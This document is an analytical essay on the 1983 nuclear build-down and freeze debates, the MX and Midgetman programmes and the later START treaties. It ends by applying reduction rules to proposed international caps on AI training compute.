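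He wanted the United States to go ahead even if Moscow refused. It would stop deploying MIRVed ICBMs after about 1990 and reserve the right to match every Soviet warhead with a single-warhead missile, although he expected a smaller number to be enough. He pointed out in *Time* that Moscow could limit the American force at any time by cutting its own warheads. This would give the Soviet Union a continuing reason to reduce without a treaty, but the threat would be credible only if Congress would pay for the missiles. Matching the 5,500 Soviet ICBM warheads one for one would have meant building more than five times as many ICBMs as the United States then had.

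Kissinger also proposed that the United States begin deploying the MX in 1986, but postpone deployment if the Soviet Union agreed to destroy its SS-18s over three years, and give up the MX once they were gone. As an alternative to a force of only single-warhead missiles, he suggested in Time a mix of about 300 single-warhead missiles and no more than 200 MIRVed missiles and bombers.

### The April 1983 package

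Reagan appointed a commission on the future of the ICBM force on 3 January, after the House voted 245 to 176 against paying for MX production. Brent Scowcroft, a retired Air Force general and former national security adviser, chaired it, and Kissinger was one of its senior counselors. In its April report, the President's Commission on Strategic Forces (1983) unanimously recommended three steps and insisted that none would work alone.

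The Scowcroft Commission recommended promptly putting 100 MX missiles in existing Minuteman silos. It also recommended starting engineering work on a single-warhead missile, which supporters called Midgetman. The missile would weigh about 15 tons, compared with nearly 100 for the MX. Full-scale development would start in 1987, and the first missiles would be ready in the early 1990s. The commission said arms control should set equal levels of warheads "of roughly equivalent yield" rather than mainly limit launchers.

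The commission blamed launcher limits for part of the problem. A government allowed only so many missiles has a reason to make each one large and load it with warheads, which is also the cheapest way to buy warheads because each missile needs its own guidance system. The commission wanted to reverse this trend. It considered survivable forces more important than quick reductions, whereas supporters of deep cuts mainly wanted a lower total. The commission warned against cutting warheads so fast that too few launchers remained.

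The commission was less consistent about the MX, which put ten warheads in one silo. By the arithmetic above, two Soviet warheads aimed at a silo would destroy an average of 2.88 American warheads if it held a three-warhead Minuteman III, and 9.6 if it held an MX. Across 100 silos, the expected loss rises from 288 warheads to 960. The commission accepted this because the MX would threaten Soviet silos and command bunkers, show national will after four presidents had backed the missile, and replace ageing Titans. The MX also had the throw-weight to carry decoys if Moscow expanded its missile defences.

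The most important of these goals was leverage. The commission cited the same precedent as other critics of the freeze, the 1972 treaty on missile defences, and argued that Moscow would not give up large ICBMs while the United States was cancelling its only new one. Reagan accepted the package in a letter of 19 April and chose Warren Air Force Base for the MX (Reagan Library, 1983). The first 50 missiles would replace the Minutemen of one squadron there, and the next 50 would replace those of another.

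### Relaxing the 850-missile limit

Reagan's own START proposal discouraged a shift to single-warhead missiles. It allowed 5,000 missile warheads but only 850 missiles, so every single-warhead missile took a place that could have gone to a missile with ten. In Tinajero's projection, the United States would have 100 MXs and 288 Trident IIs, carrying 3,880 warheads in total, which left room under the limits for 462 more missiles and 1,120 more warheads. If the United States filled all 462 places with single-warhead missiles, it would be 658 warheads short of the ceiling, and a Soviet Union that kept more MIRVed missiles would not.

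On 8 June, Reagan said in *Remarks Announcing Changes in the United States Position at the Strategic Arms* (1983) that the limit "could constrain the evolution we seek towards small, single-warhead ICBM's" and that his negotiators would relax it. He gave no new number, but a secret White House directive of 14 June, since declassified, allowed "up to 1250" missiles, with some flexibility on the exact figure.

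Under the new limit of 1,250 missiles, the force in Tinajero's projection could include 862 small Midgetman missiles and would fall only 258 warheads short of the 5,000-warhead ceiling. But if the United States dropped the MX and relied on Midgetman and 288 Trident IIs, as the commission's long-term aims might suggest, it would have 3,842 warheads, 1,158 below the ceiling. The new limit left room for Midgetman, but a country that wanted to reach the warhead ceiling still had reason to prefer missiles that carried more warheads.

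The directive explains why officials did not abolish the limit. They thought the Soviet Union was better placed to deploy large numbers of extra small missiles. They also worried about Soviet launchers that could be reloaded, and about the effect on future missile defences. They feared that a treaty limiting only missile warheads would set a bad precedent for bombers, where the United States preferred to limit aircraft. The first concern applies directly to the commission's plan, because a rule that favours small missiles helps whichever country can build them faster.

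The same directive ordered a study of weight limits that would also have favoured small missiles. One option allowed 225 kilograms for each new warhead on a MIRVed missile and 400 kilograms, almost 80 percent more, for a warhead carried alone. According to Clark's September 1983 paper, the American draft treaty included separate weight ceilings like these but left the figures blank for negotiation. American negotiators also offered to replace the sub-limits on Soviet ICBMs with a direct limit on throw-weight.

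By September the officials were considering applying the limit of 2,500 ICBM warheads only to MIRVed ICBMs. This would have exempted small missiles from any separate limit on land-based warheads, a clearer advantage than the 1,250 figure gave them. But many of the officials saw no need for further changes until Moscow responded to those already made.

### A remedy that a freeze would have banned

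Midgetman addressed the complaint about vulnerable missiles more directly than equal ceilings or the two-for-one rule. It was a new mobile missile, the kind of safer weapon that critics wanted to keep the right to build, and Forsberg's freeze would have banned it. The freeze would have allowed the United States to remove two of the three warheads from each Minuteman III, which would have made those silos poor targets. But the United States would have given up 1,100 warheads and left the missiles in fixed silos.

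The commission did not expect small missiles before the early 1990s, so American silos would have been about as vulnerable for the rest of the 1980s with or without a freeze. A freeze that lasted only a few years before reductions began would have delayed Midgetman but not necessarily prevented it, and the two governments could have exempted mobile single-warhead missiles from the start. The lock-in argument is therefore strong against a long freeze without exceptions but much weaker against a short or selective one.

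The commission itself weakened the complaint by denying that the silos were in immediate danger when considered together with the rest of the American force. It reasoned that if the Soviet Union launched its ICBMs and submarine missiles at the same time, the missiles from submarines near the American coast would hit the bomber bases more than a quarter of an hour before the ICBMs reached the silos, and the United States could fire its own ICBMs in the interval. If the Soviets delayed the submarine missiles so that everything arrived together, most of the bombers on alert would already have taken off.

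This argument holds only while submarine missiles are too inaccurate to destroy silos. Scowcroft told the Senate Armed Services Committee this on 18 April, according to the Federation of American Scientists. The Federation expected the Soviet Union to copy the accurate Trident II, due in 1989, within a few years. It expected that the Soviets could then strike silos and bomber bases at the same time, with ten minutes' warning.

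The Federation's own proposal was a "Ballistic Missile Holiday", an agreement to build no new types of ICBM or submarine missile. Brezhnev had offered in 1981 to discuss a ban on new submarine missiles, and the Federation thought that Washington could trade the Trident II for protection from its Soviet counterpart. This partial freeze would have stopped Midgetman, but also one future threat that Midgetman was meant to survive. Silos would have stayed vulnerable to the SS-18s and SS-19s already in place. The commission's plan offered more protection for land-based missiles, while the holiday would have protected the force as a whole.

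### Cost

Spreading warheads over more missiles is expensive. The commission estimated that its package would cost $19.9 billion for the fiscal years 1984 to 1988, in 1982 dollars, which was $3 billion less than Dense Pack. Of this, $14.6 billion was for the MX and $5.3 billion was for developing the small missile, Midgetman, and studying how to base it. The package cost less partly because most of Midgetman's production and deployment would come after 1988. The Federation of American Scientists cited cost estimates of $750 for each family of four, or about $44 billion for the whole American population.

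The commission replied that greater stability was worth the price, and that a treaty with low warhead levels would reduce the number of missiles needed. The Federation's better objection was that if ICBMs need not survive on their own, as the commission now said, there was little reason to spend tens of billions on one designed to do so. The commission wanted the missile as insurance in case the Soviet Union learned to find submarines. But it also expected submarines to stay hard to find for a long time, so in the near term the country would be spending heavily to guard against an unlikely danger.

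Mobile missiles also made verification harder. The Federation compared them with cruise missiles, which were small and easy to hide. Kissinger had accepted that low limits needed good inspection, and proposed setting the permitted number high enough that no undetected violation could matter. At his figure of 500 missiles a side, 100 hidden missiles would add 20 percent to one side's force.

### The MX in old silos

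Steven Miller, an arms control specialist at Harvard, thought the commission had designed a political bargain that would give Reagan the MX and little else. In *Leaning on Scowcroft*, Miller (1983) noted that supporters of Midgetman and of arms control were to accept the MX at once in return for a missile ten years away and a treaty nobody could guarantee. The MX would be nearly as vulnerable as the Minutemen it replaced. It would also replace the newer Minuteman IIIs and leave the older Minuteman IIs in service, so it was hard to justify as a way to replace ageing missiles. The submarine-launched Trident II could also attack Soviet silos.

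Congress had long taken the same view of the silos. In 1976 a conference committee barred the Pentagon from spending money on putting the MX in fixed silos, and in 1982 the Senate Armed Services Committee called for an end to work on the idea.

The commission's best reply was that the MX would give the United States leverage in negotiations. Miller called this argument plausible and impossible to disprove, but doubted that 100 MXs could bring Moscow to terms when it had over 600 missiles of similar size or larger. He added that the two sides had reached both SALT agreements despite large differences between their forces. The argument would also have been stronger if the commission had offered to trade the MX, as Kissinger did. Instead, it asked for deployment first, and the Federation called the missile "a non-negotiable bargaining chip".

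### Would Moscow follow?

A single-warhead force was safe only if the Soviet Union also cut its warheads, and the commission had no good way to ensure this. Harold Brown, a former defense secretary and senior counselor to the commission, wrote in a supplemental statement that basing the small missile safely would require major limits on warheads. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Artful Compromise on Missiles* agreed with much of the report but complained that it never explained why Moscow would accept rules that took away its ICBM advantage.

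Officials described the MX and the Trident II as a way to encourage the Soviet Union to move, in the words of Clark's paper, "from large silo-based ICBMs toward smaller mobile ICBMs". These accurate American missiles would make warheads in Soviet silos as vulnerable as those in American silos.

The arithmetic of a missile exchange supports this explanation more than the commission acknowledged. The commission described 100 MXs as too few to attack every Soviet silo, and with two warheads per silo they could cover only 500 of nearly 1,400. But if the United States aimed at all 308 SS-18s and 192 of the SS-19s, and each warhead had an 80 percent chance of success, it would destroy about 4,060 of the 5,500 Soviet ICBM warheads. Moscow therefore had a real reason to move warheads out of its large silos, but in a crisis it would have had the same reason to fire them early or to strike the MXs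 first.

The Federation expected a different response. Its director told the senators, "The Russians don't throw things away!" Soviet leaders might just add missiles, or they might judge their forces as a whole and decide that exposed silos did not matter much.

### What the two countries built

The commission's final report, in April 1984, repeated its call for 100 MXs and a small missile, according to Reagan Library (1984) records. In early 1985 Reagan was still asking Congress to release money for the MX, and the White House's *The President's Report on Continuing the Acquisition of the Peacekeeper (MX) Missile* defended putting it in the old silos. Later that year Congress limited the number in those silos to 50 until the administration found a safer way to base the rest. The Air Force had all 50 in service at Warren by the end of 1988. It planned to move the MX onto trains, but President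 George H. W. Bush cancelled the plan in September 1991. The Air Force retired the last MX in 2005.

Midgetman never entered service. An Air Force analysis described in a press report, *2 Panels Urge a Halt in Nuclear Testing*, assumed that 500 would be deployed on hardened mobile launchers. The missile was first flight-tested in 1989, and Bush cancelled it in January 1992, just after the Soviet Union broke up. The United States built 50 ten-warhead MX missiles but dropped the 500 single-warhead ones, although each force would have carried 500 warheads. To destroy an average of 480 of those warheads, an attacker would have needed 100 warheads against MX missiles in silos and 1,000 against Midgetman, even if it had also been based in silos.

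The Soviet Union deployed the SS-25, a single-warhead missile carried on a large truck, from 1985, and the ten-warhead SS-24, based in silos and on trains, from 1987. By 1991 it had nearly 300 SS-25s and about 90 SS-24s, so the SS-24 force carried roughly three times as many warheads. It had also kept all 308 of its SS-18 launchers.

Soviet designers had chosen a mobile single-warhead missile, the SS-25, before anyone in Washington proposed a treaty to encourage such missiles. The commission mentioned in its report that the Soviet Union had tested two new ICBMs since October 1982, which were the SS-24 and the SS-25. The designers most likely chose a mobile single-warhead missile because they worried that their silos were vulnerable, but the same worry could also lead to a mobile missile with ten warheads, the SS-24. American programmes may have affected how many SS-25s the Soviet Union built.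 START II, signed in 1993, would have banned MIRVed ICBMs.

The SS-25 also raised a problem under SALT II, which permitted each side only one new type of ICBM. Moscow declared the SS-24 as its new type and described the SS-25 as an improved version of the old SS-13. The Reagan administration called the SS-25 a violation. The limit, which both governments were supposed to be observing, thus counted against the safer of the two Soviet missiles. The commission had foreseen a similar problem for the United States, since the MX would use up the American allowance, but it expected the treaty to expire before Midgetman was ready for testing.

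## Getting the rule accepted: Congress, Moscow and the later treaties

A rule for reductions needed the consent of Congress, which could refuse to pay for the new American missiles, and of the Soviet Union, which had to sign the treaty. By the end of 1983 the White House had accepted a version of the build-down sponsors' rule, largely because of votes in Congress, but the Soviet Union had not agreed to any version.

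### The House votes on a substitute

In the spring of 1983 the House voted on the build-down as a substitute for the freeze resolution. It lost by 229 votes to 190, a result that 20 members could have reversed by changing sides. In August 1982 a substitute calling for reductions before a freeze had won by two votes. The most likely reason for the change is that the Democrats gained 26 House seats in the November 1982 election.

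The resolution that the House then passed on 4 May, by 278 votes to 149, differed considerably from Forsberg's freeze. One amendment would have ended the freeze unless reductions followed within a specified time. This was a partial concession to critics who expected the Soviet Union to be content with frozen levels, because an expiry date would have given Moscow a reason to keep negotiating. But the resolution could not compel Reagan to propose a freeze, and the Republican-controlled Senate had not agreed to it.

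### A smaller and more dangerous force

Supporters of the freeze objected that a build-down would allow more dangerous weapons even as the total number fell. The Federation of American Scientists argued that weapon designers, left to their own preferences, "will simply buy the most dangerous weapons". It also said that even an interim freeze would need vigilance and careful drafting.

Tinajero's projection of the American force under a 5,000-warhead ceiling quantifies the objection. In 1982 the United States had about 2,100 Minuteman warheads to use against Soviet silos, and its submarine missiles were too inaccurate to add to them. In the projected force, the total number of warheads would fall by a third, but the number able to threaten silos, and so most useful in a first strike, would more than double to nearly 5,000 because submarines would carry the accurate Trident II.

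The October 1983 rules would have allowed this. Deploying 1,000 MX warheads at two for one and 2,880 Trident II warheads at three for two would have required a net reduction of 1,000 + 1,440 = 2,440 warheads. The yearly minimum would have required a larger reduction anyway, of 3,800, from 8,800 accountable warheads to 5,000. The United States could have made all those cuts in older weapons and kept every new missile in the projection.

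The sponsors' September plan was a partial answer. It required removing three old warheads for each new one deployed on a MIRVed ICBM, added a second reduction, in destructive capacity, and allowed safer new weapons that a freeze would forbid. But the October offer dropped the three-for-one ratio and left the second reduction open for discussion. Neither proposal would have limited the accuracy that made the Trident II a threat to silos.

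The objection is weaker on the Soviet side. According to the September paper for Clark, the Soviet Union would probably deploy no more than about 3,400 warheads on ICBMs under a 5,000-warhead ceiling, compared with some 5,500 at the time. A freeze would have left all 5,500 in place. The build-down was meant to reassure both sides, but it might have given Soviet planners more to fear and American planners less.

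### Votes for the MX

Funding votes gave Congress more leverage than resolutions, which could embarrass the president but not stop a missile. In December 1982, the House refused to fund MX production. After the Scowcroft Commission reported, both chambers released money for testing in May 1983, and the House narrowly approved production in July. Much of that margin came from members who wanted something in return.

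Six members led this bargaining: Cohen, Nunn and Percy in the Senate, and Gore, Les Aspin and Norman Dicks in the House. According to The Christian Science Monitor's *'Build-down' and 'bipartisanship'*, Aspin and his allies were in effect making MX money conditional on Reagan's support for the build-down. They had adopted the tactic that summer because a treaty needs two-thirds of the Senate, which meant either party could block one, and they concluded that only a position with support in both parties would last.

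The September paper shows that the tactic worked. It found no need for fundamental changes to the American negotiating position and expected little from Moscow if Washington made any, but it advised Reagan that "some form of a build-down proposal must be forthcoming" to secure support for defence programmes in the coming budget votes.

At the end of the month, officials met to prepare a presentation of the offer for the six members and the Scowcroft Commission. According to Howe's record, they mainly discussed the build-down and other changes to the START position, but also how to get the six to commit themselves to the MX. Howe expected "sustained support for MX" to be the main concern in the deliberations that followed. Rowny, who would have to negotiate the offer, was upset by a plan for a joint working group on the build-down because he feared that the Soviet delegation would use it to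 block discussion of other ideas. Howe expected the working group to be dropped from the final version, but Reagan announced it on 4 October. Reagan also added James Woolsey, a member of the Scowcroft Commission, to Rowny's delegation.

An offer made for political reasons can still have value, since governments often propose treaties partly to satisfy their own legislatures. The terms of this bargain matter more than the motive. The six members made the MX depend on what Reagan offered, regardless of Moscow's reply. Some Senate Democrats had considered a different condition that spring, under which Congress would authorize a few missiles at first and the rest only if the Soviet Union refused to reduce its heavy ones. That would have let Soviet leaders stop most of the MX force by agreeing to reductions, whereas under the bargain Congress struck, they could do little about it by negotiating.

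The Federation had doubts about either kind of trade. It warned that Americans might be getting used to trading "paper plans" for missiles the Soviet Union had already built, but it acknowledged that Soviet offers in the talks on European missiles showed the method had some potential.

### The Senate on 31 October

The Senate dealt with both ideas on 31 October, as amendments to a bill raising the limit on the federal debt. It had little time for a long debate on nuclear strategy because the existing limit was due to expire at midnight. The Republican leader, Howard Baker, said at the start of the session that he hoped to finish by about five or six o'clock, according to the Congressional Record (1983). The Senate had already agreed to hold no roll-call votes before five. The Democratic leader, Robert Byrd, offered to hold back his own amendment on Pentagon purchasing if other senators showed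 similar restraint.

The Senate set aside Kennedy's freeze amendment by 58 votes to 40. Setting an amendment aside defeats it without a direct vote on its merits, and some senators may have been thinking mainly of the debt deadline. But ten senators would have had to switch sides to save the amendment, so the deadline alone probably does not explain the defeat.

The build-down's sponsors withdrew their amendment, so the Senate did not record a vote on the rule. They needed one less than Kennedy did, because Reagan had already taken a version of the rule to Geneva. The next day the House again approved money for MX production by a narrow margin.

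### The reply from Moscow

The September paper included forecasts of how the Soviet Union would respond. These can be compared with what happened in the fifth round of START, which ran from early October to 8 December.

| American forecast, September 1983 | Soviet response, October to December 1983 |
|---|---|
| Objection that the rule did not count bomber weapons together with missile warheads | The delegation argued for a single total covering all nuclear weapons |
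| Neither acceptance nor outright rejection | The press attacked the offer, but the delegation did not formally reject it |
| Some show of interest, to encourage the build-down's backers in Congress | No sign of it in the press or the talks |
| Possibly a rival build-down on Soviet terms | None; Moscow kept to its earlier START proposal |
| No major move until the dispute over European missiles was clearer | Almost nothing new |

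The main account of the talks is a letter from Rowny to Reagan, which McFarlane, the new national security adviser, forwarded (*Memorandum From the President's Assistant for National Security Affairs (McFarlane)*). Rowny wrote that the Soviet delegation "marked time", probably to see how the European talks came out. He had told the Soviets that the United States could relate the destructive capacity of American bombers to that of Soviet missiles in some appropriate way, but they showed no interest. The only new development was a working group on measures such as advance notice of tests.

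Rowny was not a neutral witness, since in the same letter he urged Reagan to tell the public that Soviet leaders were to blame for the lack of progress. Still, his account agrees with what NATO governments were hearing in October. The Monitor reported then that Moscow had responded negatively but had not dismissed the idea. It added that American officials hoped for more interest by February, when Soviet leaders might decide that a deal before the 1984 election was their best chance.

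The Soviet press was harsher. Kartchner (1988), in *Soviet Policy Toward Strategic Arms Reductions, 1982-1987*, quotes the news agency TASS complaining that each side would get the right to deploy "new, upgraded systems of mass annihilation" while scrapping less effective ones. This is close to the Federation's objection, although the Soviet Union was developing new missiles of its own. On 23 October the party newspaper Pravda called the offer "gimmickry" and charged that it was meant to sharply cut the most important Soviet ICBMs while protecting new American weapons.

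The second half of Pravda's charge was accurate, since the October offer did leave room for every major American programme. But the article is weak evidence about the build-down in particular, because Pravda attacked simple equal ceilings and the more gradual build-down in much the same terms. In January, according to TIME's *Playing to a Western Audience*, it had described Reagan's original START proposal as a disguised plan for the "unilateral disarmament of the U.S.S.R."

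The September paper suggested that Moscow might object, perhaps without ever saying so, because it wanted to keep well over 5,000 missile warheads. The Soviet proposal on the table could have allowed more than 11,000. If this was Moscow's objection, better ratios or a different starting count would not have brought agreement.

### How the European missiles ended the round

NATO had decided in 1979 to deploy American Pershing II and cruise missiles in Western Europe from late 1983 unless negotiations on medium-range missiles removed the need. These negotiations were separate from START. Kartchner puts the new missiles' planned total at 571 warheads, against more than 1,200 on the Soviet SS-20s. In October the Soviet leader, Yuri Andropov, warned that he would break off the medium-range talks if deployment began (The Christian Science Monitor's *News In Brief*).

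The West German parliament voted for deployment on 22 November. The next day the Soviet negotiator, Yuli Kvitsinsky, met his American counterpart, Paul Nitze, for 25 minutes and discontinued the talks. TIME's *A Soviet Walkout* reports that Andropov then issued a statement calling further participation "impossible". He also announced countermeasures, including an end to the Soviet moratorium on new SS-20s in Europe.

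The START talks lasted another two weeks. On 8 December Karpov told the Americans that changes in the global strategic situation required his government to "review all the problems" under discussion, according to TIME's *Now it's START That's Stopping*. He would not set a date to resume. Reagan told reporters the same day that this was "a regular adjournment" (Reagan Library, 1983). He was right that the round had ended on schedule, but earlier rounds had closed with a date for the next one, and the Soviet refusal to set one stopped the talks for more than a year.

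Both governments had linked the two negotiations beforehand. Reagan's October directive predicted that Soviet opposition to the deployments would worsen the atmosphere of the round, and Rowny heard more and more references to the missiles in Europe as it went on. A confidential message from the Soviet Communist Party's Central Committee told a foreign party that the United States had broken off the Geneva negotiations by bringing in its missiles. Nazarkin (2024), a former Soviet diplomat who later led his country's START delegation, recalls that all arms control talks between the two countries stopped in this period, including those in which nobody had proposed a build-down.

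The breakdown is therefore poor evidence that the build-down was a bad rule. It also does not show whether the rule would have succeeded in a calmer year, because the delegations never got far enough to argue over the ratios.

### What START I kept from 1983

The two governments returned to Geneva in March 1985, the month Mikhail Gorbachev became Soviet leader. That autumn Moscow offered to cut strategic weapons by half. By December 1987, as Kartchner records, Reagan and Gorbachev had agreed on ceilings of 1,600 missiles and bombers and 6,000 warheads. They had also agreed to limit heavy missiles to 154, half the Soviet force of SS-18s. President George H. W. Bush and Gorbachev signed START I on this basis in July 1991.

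| | October 1983 offer | START I (1991) | START II (1993) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missile warheads | 5,000 | 4,900 | Up to 1,750 on submarines; one on each ICBM |
| All warheads, including bomber weapons | No combined limit | 6,000 accountable | 3,000 to 3,500 |
| Pace | About 5% of the starting number a year, or more if the ratios required it | Three phases over seven years | Two phases |
| New weapons | Allowed, at a replacement ratio | Allowed within the ceilings | Allowed within the ceilings, except MIRVed ICBMs |
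| Entry into force | Never agreed | December 1994 | Never |

START I's final limit on missile warheads was almost exactly the ceiling Reagan proposed in 1982. The treaty's phases partly served the same purpose as the yearly minimum, but they delayed more of the reductions. They allowed 8,050 missile warheads after three years, 6,750 after five and 4,900 after seven. A cut of 440 a year from 8,800 would have allowed 7,480, 6,600 and 5,720 on the same dates. START I was more permissive for the first five years and stricter by the seventh, with 1,850 of the reductions due in the last two years.

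None of the proposed replacement ratios was adopted. Under START I, a government could retire one old warhead for each new one, or none if it was still below the ceiling. Negotiators no longer had to decide whether each improved missile should trigger extra cuts, though they still had to define new types for other purposes, such as a ban on new heavy ICBMs.

The treaty also settled the argument over bombers with a compromise. The Soviet side got a single total for missile and bomber weapons. In exchange, a bomber without long-range cruise missiles counted as one warhead however many bombs and short-range missiles it carried, so an aircraft with sixteen bombs counted as one of the 6,000 warheads allowed. Unlike the counting rules proposed in 1983, which had exaggerated the size of both missile forces, START I's rules understated the bomber forces, so each country could have more than 6,000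 actual weapons and still comply.

The two governments had switched positions on mobile missiles. In 1983 the Scowcroft Commission wanted arms control to allow for a small mobile ICBM, but in 1987 the United States wanted to ban mobile missiles and the Soviet Union wanted to permit them. The most likely reasons are that mobile missiles were hard to count and that, of the two countries, only the Soviet Union had deployed any. START I eventually allowed up to 1,100 warheads on mobile ICBMs.

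### The ban on MIRVed ICBMs

START II, which Bush and the Russian president, Boris Yeltsin, signed in January 1993, went much further than the 1983 ratios in discouraging MIRVed ICBMs. It would have eliminated all SS-18s and left every remaining ICBM with a single warhead, as Kissinger had proposed ten years earlier. Russia would have had to give up most of its existing land-based force. The United States would have dismantled the MX, removed warheads from the Minuteman III and cut its submarine warheads to about half the number it expected to keep under START I.

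The US Senate approved START II in 1996. Russia's parliament approved it only in 2000, on the condition that the 1972 treaty limiting missile defences remain in force. The United States left the 1972 treaty in June 2002, and Russia announced the next day that it no longer considered itself bound by START II.

The United States made many of the cuts START II required, even though the treaty never took effect. By 2014 it had retired the MX and reduced every Minuteman III to one warhead. Russia kept MIRVed ICBMs and built new ones, which the treaty would have prohibited. The treaty failed because of a dispute over missile defences, which no version of the build-down covered.

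### Why the Soviet Union agreed to cuts

The timing points first to Gorbachev as the reason the Soviet position changed. Kartchner found only one significant change in the Soviet START position from the opening of the talks in 1982 to the end of 1983, and he concluded that Moscow's main aim had been to preserve the existing balance. Gorbachev took office in March 1985, and within seven months his government proposed cuts of 50 percent. American weapons programmes and the American demand for deep cuts were much the same before and after he took office, so they cannot easily explain why the Soviet position changed that year.

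Kartchner suggests that Soviet leaders accepted halving the SS-18 force because silos were becoming vulnerable to the MX and the Trident II, and because they wanted more of their warheads on mobile missiles. This is plausible, and it is what Clark's officials had hoped for in 1983. But when Reagan and Gorbachev agreed to that cut in December 1987, the Trident II was more than two years from entering service and Congress had limited the MX to 50 silos. Any pressure came mostly from weapons that the Soviet Union expected to face later. That supports critics of the freeze, who said planned weapons could bring concessions, more than it supports deploying the MX early.

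The influence of the Strategic Defense Initiative, Reagan's programme for defences against missiles, is harder to judge. The Heritage Foundation's *U.S.-Soviet Arms Talks* (1986) reports that the Soviet offer of October 1985 was conditional on American restraint on the programme, which suggests that Moscow would have conceded a good deal to stop it. As late as May 1987, Moscow insisted that it would not agree to START without an agreement on space weapons. By December it had settled for a promise to stay in the 1972 treaty for a limited period, its length not yet agreed, and in 1991 Gorbachev signed START I without having stopped the programme. If fear of missile defences had been his main reason for reducing, he would probably have held out for more.

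Public pressure had its clearest effect in Washington. The freeze campaign helped bring about the votes in Congress that led to the October offer, and the September paper is unusually direct evidence of this. It is harder to link the campaign to Soviet reductions. Kartchner argues that in 1982 and 1983 Soviet diplomats used Western opposition to new American weapons to limit those weapons without accepting deep cuts. If so, the pressure may even have delayed Soviet concessions. The campaign had also passed its peak before Gorbachev took office. It could still have helped indirectly by keeping Reagan committed to negotiations while Moscow was offering little.

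Gorbachev's decisions therefore best explain when the cuts came, while American demands had more influence on their form. A ceiling of 4,900 missile warheads and a halved heavy missile force are closer to what Reagan asked for in 1982 than to anything Brezhnev or Andropov proposed. The build-down contributed less than Gorbachev's decisions or American demands, since its most distinctive feature, the replacement ratio, appeared in none of the treaties.

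### After New START

START I expired in December 2009. New START, which Presidents Barack Obama and Dmitry Medvedev signed in April 2010, limited each country to 1,550 deployed warheads and 700 deployed missiles and bombers. It set equal ceilings, allowed modernization within them and gave both governments seven years to comply. It did not ban MIRVed ICBMs or set a replacement ratio or a minimum yearly reduction.

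The United States and Russia extended New START by five years in 2021. Russia suspended its participation in February 2023, which ended inspections and data exchanges, but said it would keep to the numerical limits. In September 2025 President Vladimir Putin offered to observe those limits for another year after the treaty ended if the United States did the same. The treaty expired on 5 February 2026 without a successor. This removed the last treaty limits on the two countries' strategic arsenals and the legal barrier to putting warheads back on missiles with room for more, including the American Minuteman III.

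## Applying reduction rules to AI compute limits

People who want an international limit on artificial intelligence (AI) often cite nuclear treaties as precedents. Most of their proposals limit compute, the computing capacity used to train AI models and then to run them, which is called inference. The largest training runs need thousands of expensive, specialized chips, which inspectors could in principle find and count, much as the United States and the Soviet Union used satellites to count each other's missile silos.

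### What the proposals would limit

Miotti (2023), in *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap*, proposed a worldwide ban on developing AI systems above a single computing threshold, which in the terms of the nuclear debate is an equal ceiling.

The Technical Governance Team at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which wants governments to prevent superintelligence until it is safe, has written a much fuller draft. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes a coalition, led by the United States and China, that would ban new training runs using more than 10²⁴ arithmetic operations. Runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ would need approval from American and Chinese inspectors, and smaller runs would need none. The draft would also ban research that advances AI towards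 superintelligence. Within 120 days, any cluster more powerful than 16 of Nvidia's widely used H100 chips would have to move to a declared and monitored facility.

This draft combines an equal ceiling on new training with a freeze on research. The ceiling is below the amount of compute developers already use, since training the Chinese model DeepSeek-V3 took about 3 × 10²⁴ operations. Scher and colleagues justify such a low limit by citing START I and the 1922 Washington Naval Treaty, which made the naval powers scrap dozens of large warships. But their draft would not make anyone scrap chips, and owners could keep using them to run existing models.

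Plan A, which Axios' *First look* (2026) reported in July, is a proposal from the AI Futures Project, a nonprofit research group, to delay superintelligence to 2040. According to Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026), whose author contributed some of the plan's text, the United States and China would jointly control the supply of new chips and move existing ones into data centres that both could audit. Both countries would observe the same ceiling on AI capability, raising it together until the mid-2030s and then freezing it at about the level of the best human experts.

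Daniel Kokotajlo, who co-wrote it, described two further provisions in an interview that Rodriguez and Cox (2026) published. Tradable compute allowances would limit compute growth to one doubling a year, and if the deal broke down, the two sides would destroy any data centres built after it. The second provision requires reductions, but only once the agreement has failed.

Krueger (2026), in *Systematically dismantle the AI compute supply chain*, called for the most drastic reduction. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) lists several other international proposals, including a chip agreement modelled on the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty and caps on training operations backed by chip registries. It describes them all as conceptual or in early negotiation, and notes that they depend on monitoring technology that is not yet good enough.

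| Proposal | What it limits | Closest nuclear rule |
|---|---|---|
| Miotti | AI development above one computing threshold | Equal ceiling |
| Scher and colleagues | New training runs and AI research | Equal ceiling on training, freeze on research |
| Plan A | AI capability, with joint control of chips | Equal ceiling that rises, then a freeze |
| Krueger | The supply chain for AI chips | Required reduction |

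None of these proposals contains a build-down, under which a country could install new chips only if it retired a larger amount of old capacity. The calculations below are therefore hypothetical, applying the 1983 rules to invented totals.

### A leader with 100 units and a follower with 20

Suppose the leading country has 100 units of computing capacity and its rival has 20. Over some period, the leader wants to add 10 units and the rival wants to add 8.

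| Rule | Leader | Follower | Ratio | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Freeze | 100 | 20 | 5 | 80 |
| Both sides halve | 50 | 10 | 5 | 40 |
| Equal ceiling of 20 | 20 | 20 | 1 | 0 |
| Two for one by capacity | 90 | 12 | 7.5 | 78 |

A freeze and a halving both leave the leader with five times as much compute as the follower. The equal ceiling takes 80 units from the leader and nothing from the follower. Under two for one, the leader retires 20 units and the follower 16. Their net losses are similar, at 10 and 8 units, but the leader loses a tenth of its capacity and the follower loses two-fifths.

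For training, the ratio between the two sides' capacities is usually more informative than the difference. A run that would take the leader one month at full capacity would take the follower five months before the build-down and seven and a half months afterwards. The difference narrows from 80 units to 78, so one could still claim that the build-down brought the two sides closer.

In the nuclear examples, the side that built more fell behind. With unequal starting totals, the smaller side can fall further behind even if it builds less. To keep the ratio at five, the smaller side could add only one unit for every five the larger side added, or 2 units instead of 8.

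The yearly minimum would not solve this problem. In the October 1983 offer, both sides started from the same total, so 5 percent meant the same number for each. If the leader and the follower each had to give up 5 units a year, the follower would have none left after four years, while the leader would still have 80. Cutting 5 percent of each side's own starting total would be fairer, but it would take only 5 units a year from the leader and 1 from the follower. Given their building plans, the two-for-one rule already requires larger cuts than that, so the ratio would still widen.

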